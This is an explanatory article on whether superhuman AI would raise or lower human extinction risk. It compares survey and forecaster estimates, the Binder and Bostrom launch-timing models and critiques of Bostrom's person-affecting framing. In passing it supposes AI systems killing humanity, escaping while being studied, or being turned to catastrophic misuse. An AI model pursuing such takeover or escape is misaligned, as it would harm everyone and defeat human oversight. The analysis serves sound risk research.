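# Would superhuman AI raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and could it force humanity to become wiser?

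## The two questions and the terms needed to answer them

Superhuman AI is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies are trying to build one, and researchers have argued for about two decades over how it would affect humanity's chances of survival. It might kill everyone, either because someone directed it to or because people stood in the way of some other goal. It might also help people stop pandemics, avoid wars and contain other technologies that could kill everyone.

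People arguing about this tend to treat two questions as one. The first is whether superhuman AI would raise or lower total extinction risk, meaning the probability that every human dies, from any cause, within a stated period. The second is whether its arrival would make people and their institutions wiser.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose an AI system checks every order for synthetic DNA in the world and blocks the dangerous ones. Engineered pandemics become much less likely, but nobody has learned anything, and people would be just as careless as before if the operators switched the system off. Or suppose governments learn from a run of accidents, set up competent regulators and slow the race between companies, but still lose control of a system because the engineering problem is too hard for even good judgement to solve. Humanity would then die out despite being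 wiser than ever before. The questions are connected because wiser governments would make better decisions about when to build superhuman AI and how much testing to require first, though this helps only if they become wiser before it is built.

### Extinction, existential risk, alignment and wisdom

Extinction means that every human dies. Existential risk is the broader probability of either extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Figures for existential risk can be hard to compare because papers define that loss differently. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the long-run course of events, perhaps while living in comfort. In the economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell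 and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. If people were rich and contented but had no say over humanity's future, that would be an existential catastrophe under the Sienickis' definition, but arguably not under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's.

Sienicki and Sienicki also hold that a prediction of extinction needs its own argument. People live on every continent in very different circumstances, and some of them could adapt after a war, a financial collapse or a failure of communications. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why attempts to intervene would fail, and then why survival and recovery would fail. So a survey question that combines extinction with disempowerment gives only an upper limit on how likely respondents think extinction is.

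An AI system is aligned if its goals and conduct fit what its makers or humanity intend. Those intentions may differ. A system that helps its owner design a virus is aligned with the owner, but the virus could still kill everyone.

Wisdom is good judgement about what to aim for and how to act under uncertainty, including knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Institutions can be wise as well as people. For example, a regulator shows some wisdom when it withholds a licence because it cannot tell from its tests whether a product is safe. There is no measure of wisdom as clear as a count of deaths, so researchers use things they can measure, such as the accuracy of forecasts. People can improve on those without becoming wiser in general.

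### State risk and step risk

*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gave the question about extinction its usual form by treating AI as both a threat and a possible help against other threats. In the chapter, published in Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky mainly warned against overconfidence. He argued that people think they understand AI far better than they do, and that they had no data from which to calculate the danger. He and Nate Soares now hold that everyone will die if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

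In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom added a distinction between state risks and step risks that most later work relies on. A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, so it grows over time. For example, the longer nuclear arsenals stay on alert, the more likely it is that someone will fire them. A step risk comes from making one particular change, and making it faster does not reduce the risk in proportion. Running across a minefield at double speed does not halve the danger. Many authors now call step risk transition risk. For AI, transition risk is the one-off risk of moving from a world without superhuman AI to a world with it. Background risk is the extinction risk per year from everything else.

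If a superhuman AI arrives safely, it could then lower background risk, as people hope, or raise it. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, includes the argument that large projects have so far needed many workers, and few people will work on a project to end humanity. If AI does the labour, a handful of people may be enough. The list also includes the reply that this argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

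### How a yearly risk adds up

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 0.999 chance of surviving each year. Its chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so the probability of extinction within the century is about 9.5%. That is slightly less than 100 times the annual rate, because extinction can happen only once.

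Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the rule for a hazard rate δ that changes over time. The probability of surviving to time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds),

which is e raised to minus the area under the hazard curve. If the rate stays constant, the area grows without limit. At 0.1% a year the chance of survival falls to one half after about 690 years and goes on falling towards zero. Humanity has some chance of an indefinitely long future only if the hazard rate shrinks fast enough to keep the total area finite. The time of perils is the hypothesis that this will happen: extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period.

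The 9.5% is also a threshold for judging transition risk. A machine that eliminated a background risk of 0.1% a year for the whole century would lower total extinction risk if its arrival carried less than a 9.5% chance of killing everyone, and raise it if the chance were higher. This comparison leaves aside how much safer the machine might become if people waited.

Much depends on how large the background risk is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), whose result Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, used the long record of large natural catastrophes and the typical survival of other mammal species to estimate a natural extinction rate below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century. A transition risk of just 1% would equal at least 8,700 years of natural extinction risk. If asteroids and volcanoes were the only other dangers, nobody could justify building a risky AI as protection. The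 case for AI as protection therefore rests almost entirely on present and future human-made dangers, such as engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, and estimates of those risks rest on opinion because no comparable record exists.

### Published estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, based on his own judgement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from specialists and from superforecasters, who are people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. The participants then tried to change one another's minds. They finished before ChatGPT appeared, so their AI forecasts are out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, found large disagreements between specialists and generalists. *Results from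 an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes its follow-up study with eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, gives the previous round's result and the text of the question. Another AI Impacts question is about AI's overall effect on humanity. Manifold's prediction-market page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces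 its wording.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the most recent forecasts from a standing panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel considered a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

Individual researchers also gave public estimates in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives figures from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked there and at OpenAI. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) repeats a reported estimate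 by Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

| Estimate and date | Population | What the figure refers to | Figure | Does it count deaths that AI might prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 2019, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner | None (statistical estimate) | Human extinction from natural causes, per year | Below 1 in 870,000 | Does not concern AI |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe within 100 years, all causes | 1 in 6 | Yes, mixed in |
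| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe within 100 years from unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | No |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters; specialists | Fewer than 5,000 humans left by 2100, any cause | Medians 1%; 6% | Yes, mixed in |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters; AI specialists | Fewer than 5,000 humans left by 2100, because of AI | Medians 0.38%; 3% | No |
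| AI Impacts, 2022; wording in Manifold | AI researchers | Overall long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence: "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5% | In part |
| AI Impacts, 2023, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 1,321 AI researchers | AI progress causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | No |
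| AI Impacts, December 2024, published September 2026, in Portfolio | AI researchers | The same question as in 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of humanity dying within five years because of AI, by 2100 | Medians 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of humanity dying within five years from any cause, by 2100 | Median 15% (rapid progress) | Yes, mixed in |
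| Hubinger, September 2026, in the Los Angeles Times | One researcher | Human extinction from AI within a decade | Over 10% | No |
| Hinton, September 2026, in IBTimes Australia | One researcher | AI killing all humans within a decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | No |
| Nanda, September 2026, in SMARTmania | One researcher | Human extinction, no period stated | At least 10% | No |
| Irving, September 2026, in SMARTmania | One researcher | Human extinction, no period stated | About 50% | No |
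| Williams, September 2026, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* | One researcher | Human extinction within three years, absent regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | No |

### What the estimates count

Most of the AI figures cover only the deaths that AI might cause. For example, two researchers answering the AI Impacts question might both think that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. One might also think that AI would remove a 30% chance of extinction from something else, while the other thinks it would not reduce any other risk. They would both answer 10%, even though they disagree about whether AI raises or lowers total extinction risk.

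The all-cause figures are better because they describe the future the forecaster expects, including any protection AI brings. But calculating AI's net effect also requires a total for a world that never builds superhuman AI, and neither Ord nor the tournament gives one. Ord's numbers do allow a rough start. If we remove the 1 in 10 risk from AI from the 1 in 6 total and treat the dangers as independent, a little over 7% remains for the century, or about 0.08% a year. That is close to the 0.1% in the worked example, but it covers all existential catastrophes, so the risk of extinction alone must be smaller. It may also already reflect some help from AI, so the rate in a world without AI could be higher.

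The overall-impact question from AI Impacts is closer in form to a net judgement. Respondents suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. A researcher who expects AI to save humanity from a pandemic can count that among the good outcomes. But extinction is only an example of the worst outcome, and the answers don't show how much extinction risk respondents think AI would remove.

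The 2026 panel comes closest to comparing a world with rapid AI progress to one with slow progress. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. With slow progress, the median expert put the AI-related chance at 2% and attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI, which implies a total of about 7% (2% divided by 30%). By these estimates, rapid progress roughly doubles the total risk, while the risk unrelated to AI stays at about 5%. If the panel expected superhuman AI to protect people from other dangers, that 5% should have been lower with rapid progress.

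This is weak evidence for such a large conclusion. Dividing and subtracting medians gives only rough results, the threshold is a tenth of humanity rather than all of it, and superhuman AI may still arrive after 2030 in the slow world. AI-related catastrophes are also hard to separate from others. Some panellists wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a disaster without it. Even so, these forecasts suggest that AI raises the risk, and no survey in the table suggests the opposite. The institute has also asked forecasters about benefits, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that they expect large gains in health and income but almost none in life satisfaction. Those gains don't show whether AI would avert any catastrophe.

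Hinton gave an estimate but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The AI Impacts result has held up under some changes of wording. The group randomly assigns respondents variants of the question, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and its *FAQ* reports medians of 5% or 10% for all three variants in 2023. In the newest round, the mean over the pooled variants was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general question alone. But random assignment cannot fix a fault that all the variants share. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat.

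The choice of respondents seems to matter more than the wording. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The Harvard audience, which had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began, though the question was slightly different. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed Nanda and Irving for a series whose subjects it found through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that they are not representative. Another 2026 study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their estimate matches the human median, but the models learned from human writing, so the match is hardly independent evidence.

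Polls of the general public measure the share of people who hold a belief. In a Public First survey of six countries for Politico in September 2026, summarised in IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, an average of 12% of respondents agreed that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. This does not mean that the risk is 12%.

Many of these estimates also include a guess about how wisely humanity will respond. Ord's figures allow for humanity taking the dangers more seriously as they become clearer. Some forecasters in the 2026 panel gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Williams's 70% is conditional on no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, and he would presumably give a lower figure if governments had learned to act.

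## Two models of when the danger of AI is worth accepting

Someone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% still has to decide whether that is too much. The earlier break-even figure of 9.5%, for a background risk of 0.1% a year, applies only to a choice between building the machine now and never building it. People can also wait, which may give engineers time to make the machine safer but exposes everyone to the other dangers for longer. Two models of this tradeoff differ widely on how much risk to accept.

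### Binder's model

Binder published the simpler model in 2021, and Bostrom (2026) calls it minimalist in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In this model, humanity faces a background extinction rate d and can launch a superhuman AI at any time t. With probability r(t) the launch fails and everyone dies; otherwise humanity is safe for good. Safety research reduces r over time. The only aim is to maximise the chance of reaching safety, so it makes no difference whether humanity gets there in five years or five hundred.

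To get there by launching at time t, humanity must survive until t and the launch must then succeed. With a constant d, the probability of both is

W(t) = e^(−dt) × (1 − r(t)).

Waiting a little longer shrinks the chance of surviving until launch and raises the chance that the launch succeeds. The best time to launch is when the two effects balance:

−r′(t) / (1 − r(t)) = d.

The left side is the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success. Suppose the chance of success is 80% today and would be 82% next year. The gain is 2.5%, far more than a background risk of 0.1%, so humanity should wait. If the chance would rise only from 99% to 99.05%, the gain is smaller than the background risk, so humanity should launch.

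Now let r fall at a constant proportional rate k. Then −r′ = kr, the condition becomes kr = d(1 − r), and the largest transition risk worth accepting is

r* = d / (k + d).

With d = 0.1% and k = 10%, this is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If launching today carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would wait about 30 years for that risk to fall to 1%. The background risk over those 30 years plus the remaining risk at launch would total about 4%, compared with 20% for launching at once.

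The acceptable risk depends heavily on k. If safety improves by only 1% a year, the acceptable risk rises to about 9%. If safety does not improve at all, humanity should launch immediately, however dangerous the machine is, because waiting gains nothing and a constant background risk eventually kills everyone. The acceptable risk is just as sensitive to d. With the natural extinction rate of at most one in 870,000 a year and k = 10%, it is only about one in 87,000. The 1% figure therefore depends on human-made dangers, which are poorly known, as does the earlier break-even calculation.

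The model also implies that humanity should eventually launch if the background risk never falls below some fixed level. Suppose that level is 0.1% a year and a launch today would have an even chance of success. After about 690 years, the background risk alone would have cut the chance of survival to half, so waiting longer than that would be worse than launching today. But the background risk might fall without superhuman AI, for example if faster economic growth pays for more protection. If it fell quickly enough, humanity could wait until the transition risk had almost vanished.

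### What a frightened government would do

Most governments care more about their own survival than about humanity's. Suppose a government that fears a nuclear attack puts the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year. With k = 10%, the same formula gives 0.01/0.11, so the government would launch the AI at a risk of about 9%, roughly nine times the risk that is best for humanity.

Binder concluded from this that publishing a safety method could raise total risk. Suppose a careful laboratory has a method that cuts its risk to 8%, while the frightened government, without the method, is at 80%. Both then reduce their risk at a rate of 10% a year. The laboratory would reach 1% in about 21 years and launch just before the government's risk fell to 9%. The total extinction risk, including the background risk in the meantime, would be about 3%. If the laboratory instead published the method today,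 the government would launch today with a risk of 8%.

This depends on the government being far behind. If it were at 15% without the method, it would reach 9% in about five years and launch then, so keeping the method secret would leave humanity slightly worse off than publishing it. The model gives a reason to ask who will use a safety method but doesn't justify secrecy in general.

### Bostrom's surgery

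Bostrom responds to people who want to stop AI development, including Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for a global ban. He thinks building superhuman AI is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. A patient with advanced coronary disease has a small chance of dying each day, and the risk adds up. An operation carries a much larger risk of immediate death but offers many healthy years if it works. It may make sense to wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long. Bostrom puts everyone now alive in the patient's position, because ageing and disease will kill most of them within decades and a superhuman AI might cure both.

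His first calculation compares launching at once with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%. A much smaller medical gain still gives a high limit. If the AI raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

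Allowing people to wait lowers the limit considerably, as in Binder's model. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). The risk at launch, x(t), again falls at rate k. If the launch happens at time t, life expectancy is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − x(t))/m₁.

The first term is the years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it works and by life expectancy afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling the common factors gives m₁ − m₀(1 − x) + kx = 0, so the largest risk worth accepting is

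x* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

With k = 10%, this is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%.

Bostrom's Appendix A gives the best launch time instead of the threshold: t* = (1/k) ln[p₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)], where p₀ is the risk today. Putting t* into p₀e^(−kt) gives the same threshold. The numbers differ slightly because Bostrom's tables use a yearly percentage reduction. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to k = 0.105, which makes the threshold 18.6%.

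The table compares the two models for an AI whose risk starts at 20%, with Binder's d at 0.1%. The waits in the Bostrom column come from his paper, and the other figures follow from the two formulas.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Highest acceptable risk, Bostrom | Wait, Bostrom | Highest acceptable risk, Binder | Wait, Binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 9.0% | 79 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 0.94% | 29 years |
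| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 0.14% | 7.1 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 0.04% | 2.7 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best wait is long when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years. The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14.3 years for this case, which is a misprint. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, found the error by rebuilding the model, and the formula confirms the correction.

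### Why one model accepts 1% and the other 19%

If a successful AI abolished death, m₁ would be zero and Bostrom's threshold would become m₀/(m₀ + k), which is Binder's formula with m₀ in place of d. Almost all of the gap between 1% and 19% therefore comes from the yearly hazard, which is 0.1% in Binder's example and 2.5% in Bostrom's.

The hazard in Binder's model is human extinction, while in Bostrom's it is mostly individual people dying of age-related illness as others are born and humanity continues. In a world with no engineered pandemics, nuclear weapons or other threats to the species, Binder's acceptable risk would be zero, but Bostrom's would still be about 19% because people would still grow old.

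So Bostrom's result does not show that AI lowers extinction risk, and he does not claim that it does. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. In a note at the top of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he says he had also planned to work out the timing that minimises existential risk, but left it for future work "which might never get done".

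Suppose the extinction risk from launching AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, while the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year. Under Bostrom's rule, humanity launches after eight months with a total extinction risk of nearly 19%, and people now alive can expect to live about 1,120 more years on average. Under Binder's rule, humanity launches after 29 years with a total extinction risk of just under 4%, but about half of the people now alive die of ordinary causes before then, and the average falls to about 690 years. Someone who counts only people now alive therefore has a reason to launch early, while someone who also cares whether there will be any people in 200 years has a strong reason to wait.

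The commenter who found the misprint also asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the same example, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6% and still leaves people with a life expectancy of about 1,008 years. This seems to be the most damaging criticism of the early launch dates, because it keeps all of Bostrom's other assumptions and adds only a modest concern for people not yet born.

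### Bostrom's refinements

Bostrom then assumes that people care less about years in the distant future, at a discount rate of 3% a year, and that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. He also assumes that each extra year counts for less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

When safety progress is slow, the best time to launch depends heavily on these choices, which reflect how people value lifespans that nobody has ever had. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. With discounting, it is to wait 29 years. Making the later life twice as good brings the wait back to zero, and diminishing value raises it to 4.4 years. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the same changes only move the wait between 3.2 and 3.9 years.

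Another refinement separates the period before a superhuman AI exists, when safety researchers can work only with weaker systems, from the period after, when they can study the AI itself and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months after the system is ready, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. If such a system existed today with a risk of 20%, the best pause would be 1.3 years, by which time the risk would be about 10%. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

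In some of Bostrom's scenarios, people can also shorten the time before the system exists. With a five-year run-up and a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to skip the run-up and keep only the pause. This conclusion depends on the assumed burst of progress, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. His model also places all the AI risk at launch, so it leaves out the risk that a system escapes while researchers are studying it.

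He also varies the death rate, which confirms how much his results depend on ageing. If ordinary medicine cut deaths to the level he expects from AI before anyone launched, the best pause for a system that is ready now with a risk of 80% would grow from 6.3 years to 18, or to about 34 if people discount the future at only 1.5%. Bostrom told one commenter that if people somehow became safe both individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace. Another commenter pointed out that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such medical progress is without superhuman AI. In his main tables, he in effect assumes that this medical progress will not happen.

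The last addition is safety testing. The true risk is unknown, and a test fails with a probability equal to that risk, so very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and lengthens the wait by a year and a half. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because good results justify an earlier launch. The calculation assumes that the people in charge always act on the results, and Bostrom cautions that tests are valuable only if those people are willing and able to do so.

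### Would a successful AI remove the other dangers?

Both models depend on what happens after a successful launch. Binder assumes that the background risk disappears permanently. Bostrom assumes that everyone's death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old. He expects an aligned system to cure diseases and to help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

We can check how much this premise matters by supposing that the AI only reduces the background extinction rate from d to d₁. Over T years, launching now gives humanity a better chance of survival than never launching if

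(1 − r) × e^(−d₁T) > e^(−dT), or r < 1 − e^(−(d − d₁)T).

With d = 0.1% over a century, the earlier limit of 9.5% drops to 4.9% if the AI removes only half of the background risk. If it removes none, the limit is zero. If it adds to the background risk, launching reduces humanity's chance of survival even when the launch itself is perfectly safe. Bostrom's answer also depends on how much he assumes AI would raise life expectancy. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the acceptable risk with k = 10% would fall from 19% to under 7%.

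In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) gives a reason to think that even an obedient superintelligence would add to the danger. He worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen expects people to find some eventually if science continues under present institutions, and he expects superintelligence to greatly speed up the search.

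His best example is the atomic bomb. Anyone who had never heard of nuclear physics would think it impossible to destroy a city by bringing together two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, said the bomb would never go off. The fact that nobody can describe a recipe for ruin now is therefore weak evidence of safety. A more recent warning comes from biology, where researchers accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and later work produced a form that killed even vaccinated mice.

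Keeping the AI under control does not resolve this worry, because its owner might be a group like the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted weapons that would kill nearly everyone. Nielsen sees the main issue as how much power the system gives to whoever directs it, or to itself.

A defender of Binder's model could count a launch as failed if anyone later uses the AI to destroy humanity. The formulas would still hold, but r would be larger than the chance that the AI disobeys its makers. Progress in alignment research would not reduce the part of r that comes from misuse, because a more obedient AI is at least as useful to an owner who wants to destroy humanity. Rules about access and better defences might reduce that part, but neither model represents them separately.

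Nielsen believes the danger would grow, but he calls this an opinion and says a full argument would need far more space. He adds that a detailed case is hard to make, because any route to catastrophe that people can already describe did not take superhuman intelligence to find, and publishing a convincing one would be reckless. Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends partly on existing defences. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is immune. An AI that developed vaccines and detectors before anyone developed the weapons could make the world safer. That would fail only against what Nielsen calls dominant recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. The only protection against those may be to avoid discovering them.

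The good and bad effects of AI are also likely to come together. For people to live 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, AI would have to speed up biology enormously, and knowledge of that kind could help someone design a pathogen. Nielsen quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them.

Bostrom recognises part of this danger. He writes that systems just short of superhuman AI could spread bioweapons or provoke a major war, and he models a doubling of the death rate before launch. The higher rate shortens the best pause, because in his model a successful launch ends the danger. He does not model the case behind Nielsen's objection, in which the death rate rises after a successful launch. Without evidence on that case, neither model can show whether AI would lower total extinction risk.

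### Whose lives and whose consent

Most of Bostrom's critics object to the goal he chose. Jan Kulveit, in the first comment under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, wrote that a count of healthy years leaves out other things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences. His paper discusses concern for relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a delay for the sake of the young, while the young may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. He replied that wanting the world not to end belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

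That reply is incomplete because people alive now hold this preference, so a full account of their interests would include it, even on a view that gives no weight to anyone unborn. Oliver Habryka argued similarly in the same discussion that existing people care about humanity's future and that governments make plans for nuclear waste lasting hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens and often leave large debts to later generations. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations but said that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He seems right, although it is hard to say how strong the concern is. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

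One commenter tested the 97% figure by imagining a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same as with a 97% chance that everyone dies, and humanity would continue, yet almost everyone would find it horrifying. Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable. He had shown only that launching raises average life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, and he thought there might be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing a random group differently from allowing technology to progress. Even so, the example shows that average life expectancy is a poor guide to whether a gamble is fair.

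Averages also don't show who gets the benefits. A commenter asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires received the longer lives. Average life expectancy across eight billion people would rise by less than five hours, which wouldn't justify any serious risk of extinction. The commenter cousin_it objected that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Others replied that the powerful would have no economic use for human servants once machines did everything better, but cousin_it thought the powerful might still want to dominate people.

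Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, makes a different objection to the paper in *Full speed ahead!*. He calls its disclaimers a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. Kulveit had also predicted that people would use the paper this way, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

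Bostrom writes that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and he told Kulveit that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics that deserves separate study. But Habryka noted that the conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating these qualifications. The patient's family and everyone else survive a failed surgery, but a failed launch would kill them all.

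Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company or government that launches a superhuman AI decides for everyone. Häggström thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Kulveit had likewise objected that the analysis puts a social planner in the patient's place. Bostrom replied that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it, just as a patient can use a doctor's analysis and still make the final decision. He added that the processes that actually decide the matter will probably not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate".

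## A growth model in which faster technology lowers extinction risk

In their main calculations, Binder and Bostrom each use a fixed yearly rate for the dangers humanity faces before launch. But human-made dangers change with technology. Nuclear weapons raised the background risk, and better ways of detecting new diseases could lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner build a growth model that accounts for this. In the December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they conclude that faster progress in technology as a whole would usually improve humanity's chance of survival.

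### Less time at each level of danger

In the simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. As before, the chance of survival is e^(−X), where X is the area under the hazard curve. Suppose humanity takes 100 years to pass through a set of technologies that carry a hazard of 1% a year, and everything afterwards is perfectly safe. X is then 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the chance of survival is 37%. If humanity passes through the same technologies twice as fast, the danger lasts 50 years, X falls to 0.5, and the chance of survival rises to 61%.

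The same reasoning works for a hazard that rises and falls along the way. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level, and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. Then

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

Dividing the hazard per year by the speed of progress gives the hazard per step. Every step has to happen at some point, so speed changes only how many years humanity spends on each one.

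If the hazard is still rising, faster progress raises the risk over the next decade by bringing the most dangerous years closer, but it lowers total risk because humanity also gets through those years sooner. People living through an acceleration might therefore think it had made the world more dangerous. Stopping progress altogether is the worst choice in this model, since humanity would then face the present hazard for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

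All of this assumes a safe period eventually comes. If the hazard never falls far enough, X is infinite and humanity dies out at any ordinary speed of technological progress. The basic model gives no reason to expect safety, and the authors admit that anyone who relied on the model would be accelerating in "blind hope".

### Why richer people might buy more safety

To supply a reason, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption society should give up for safety. That could mean paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard rate becomes

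δ = δ̄ A^α x^β.

A is now also the most that people could consume, x is the share of it that they do consume, and δ̄ sets the overall scale. The hazard rises by α% when technology advances by 1% and x stays the same, and it falls by β% when people cut x by 1%.

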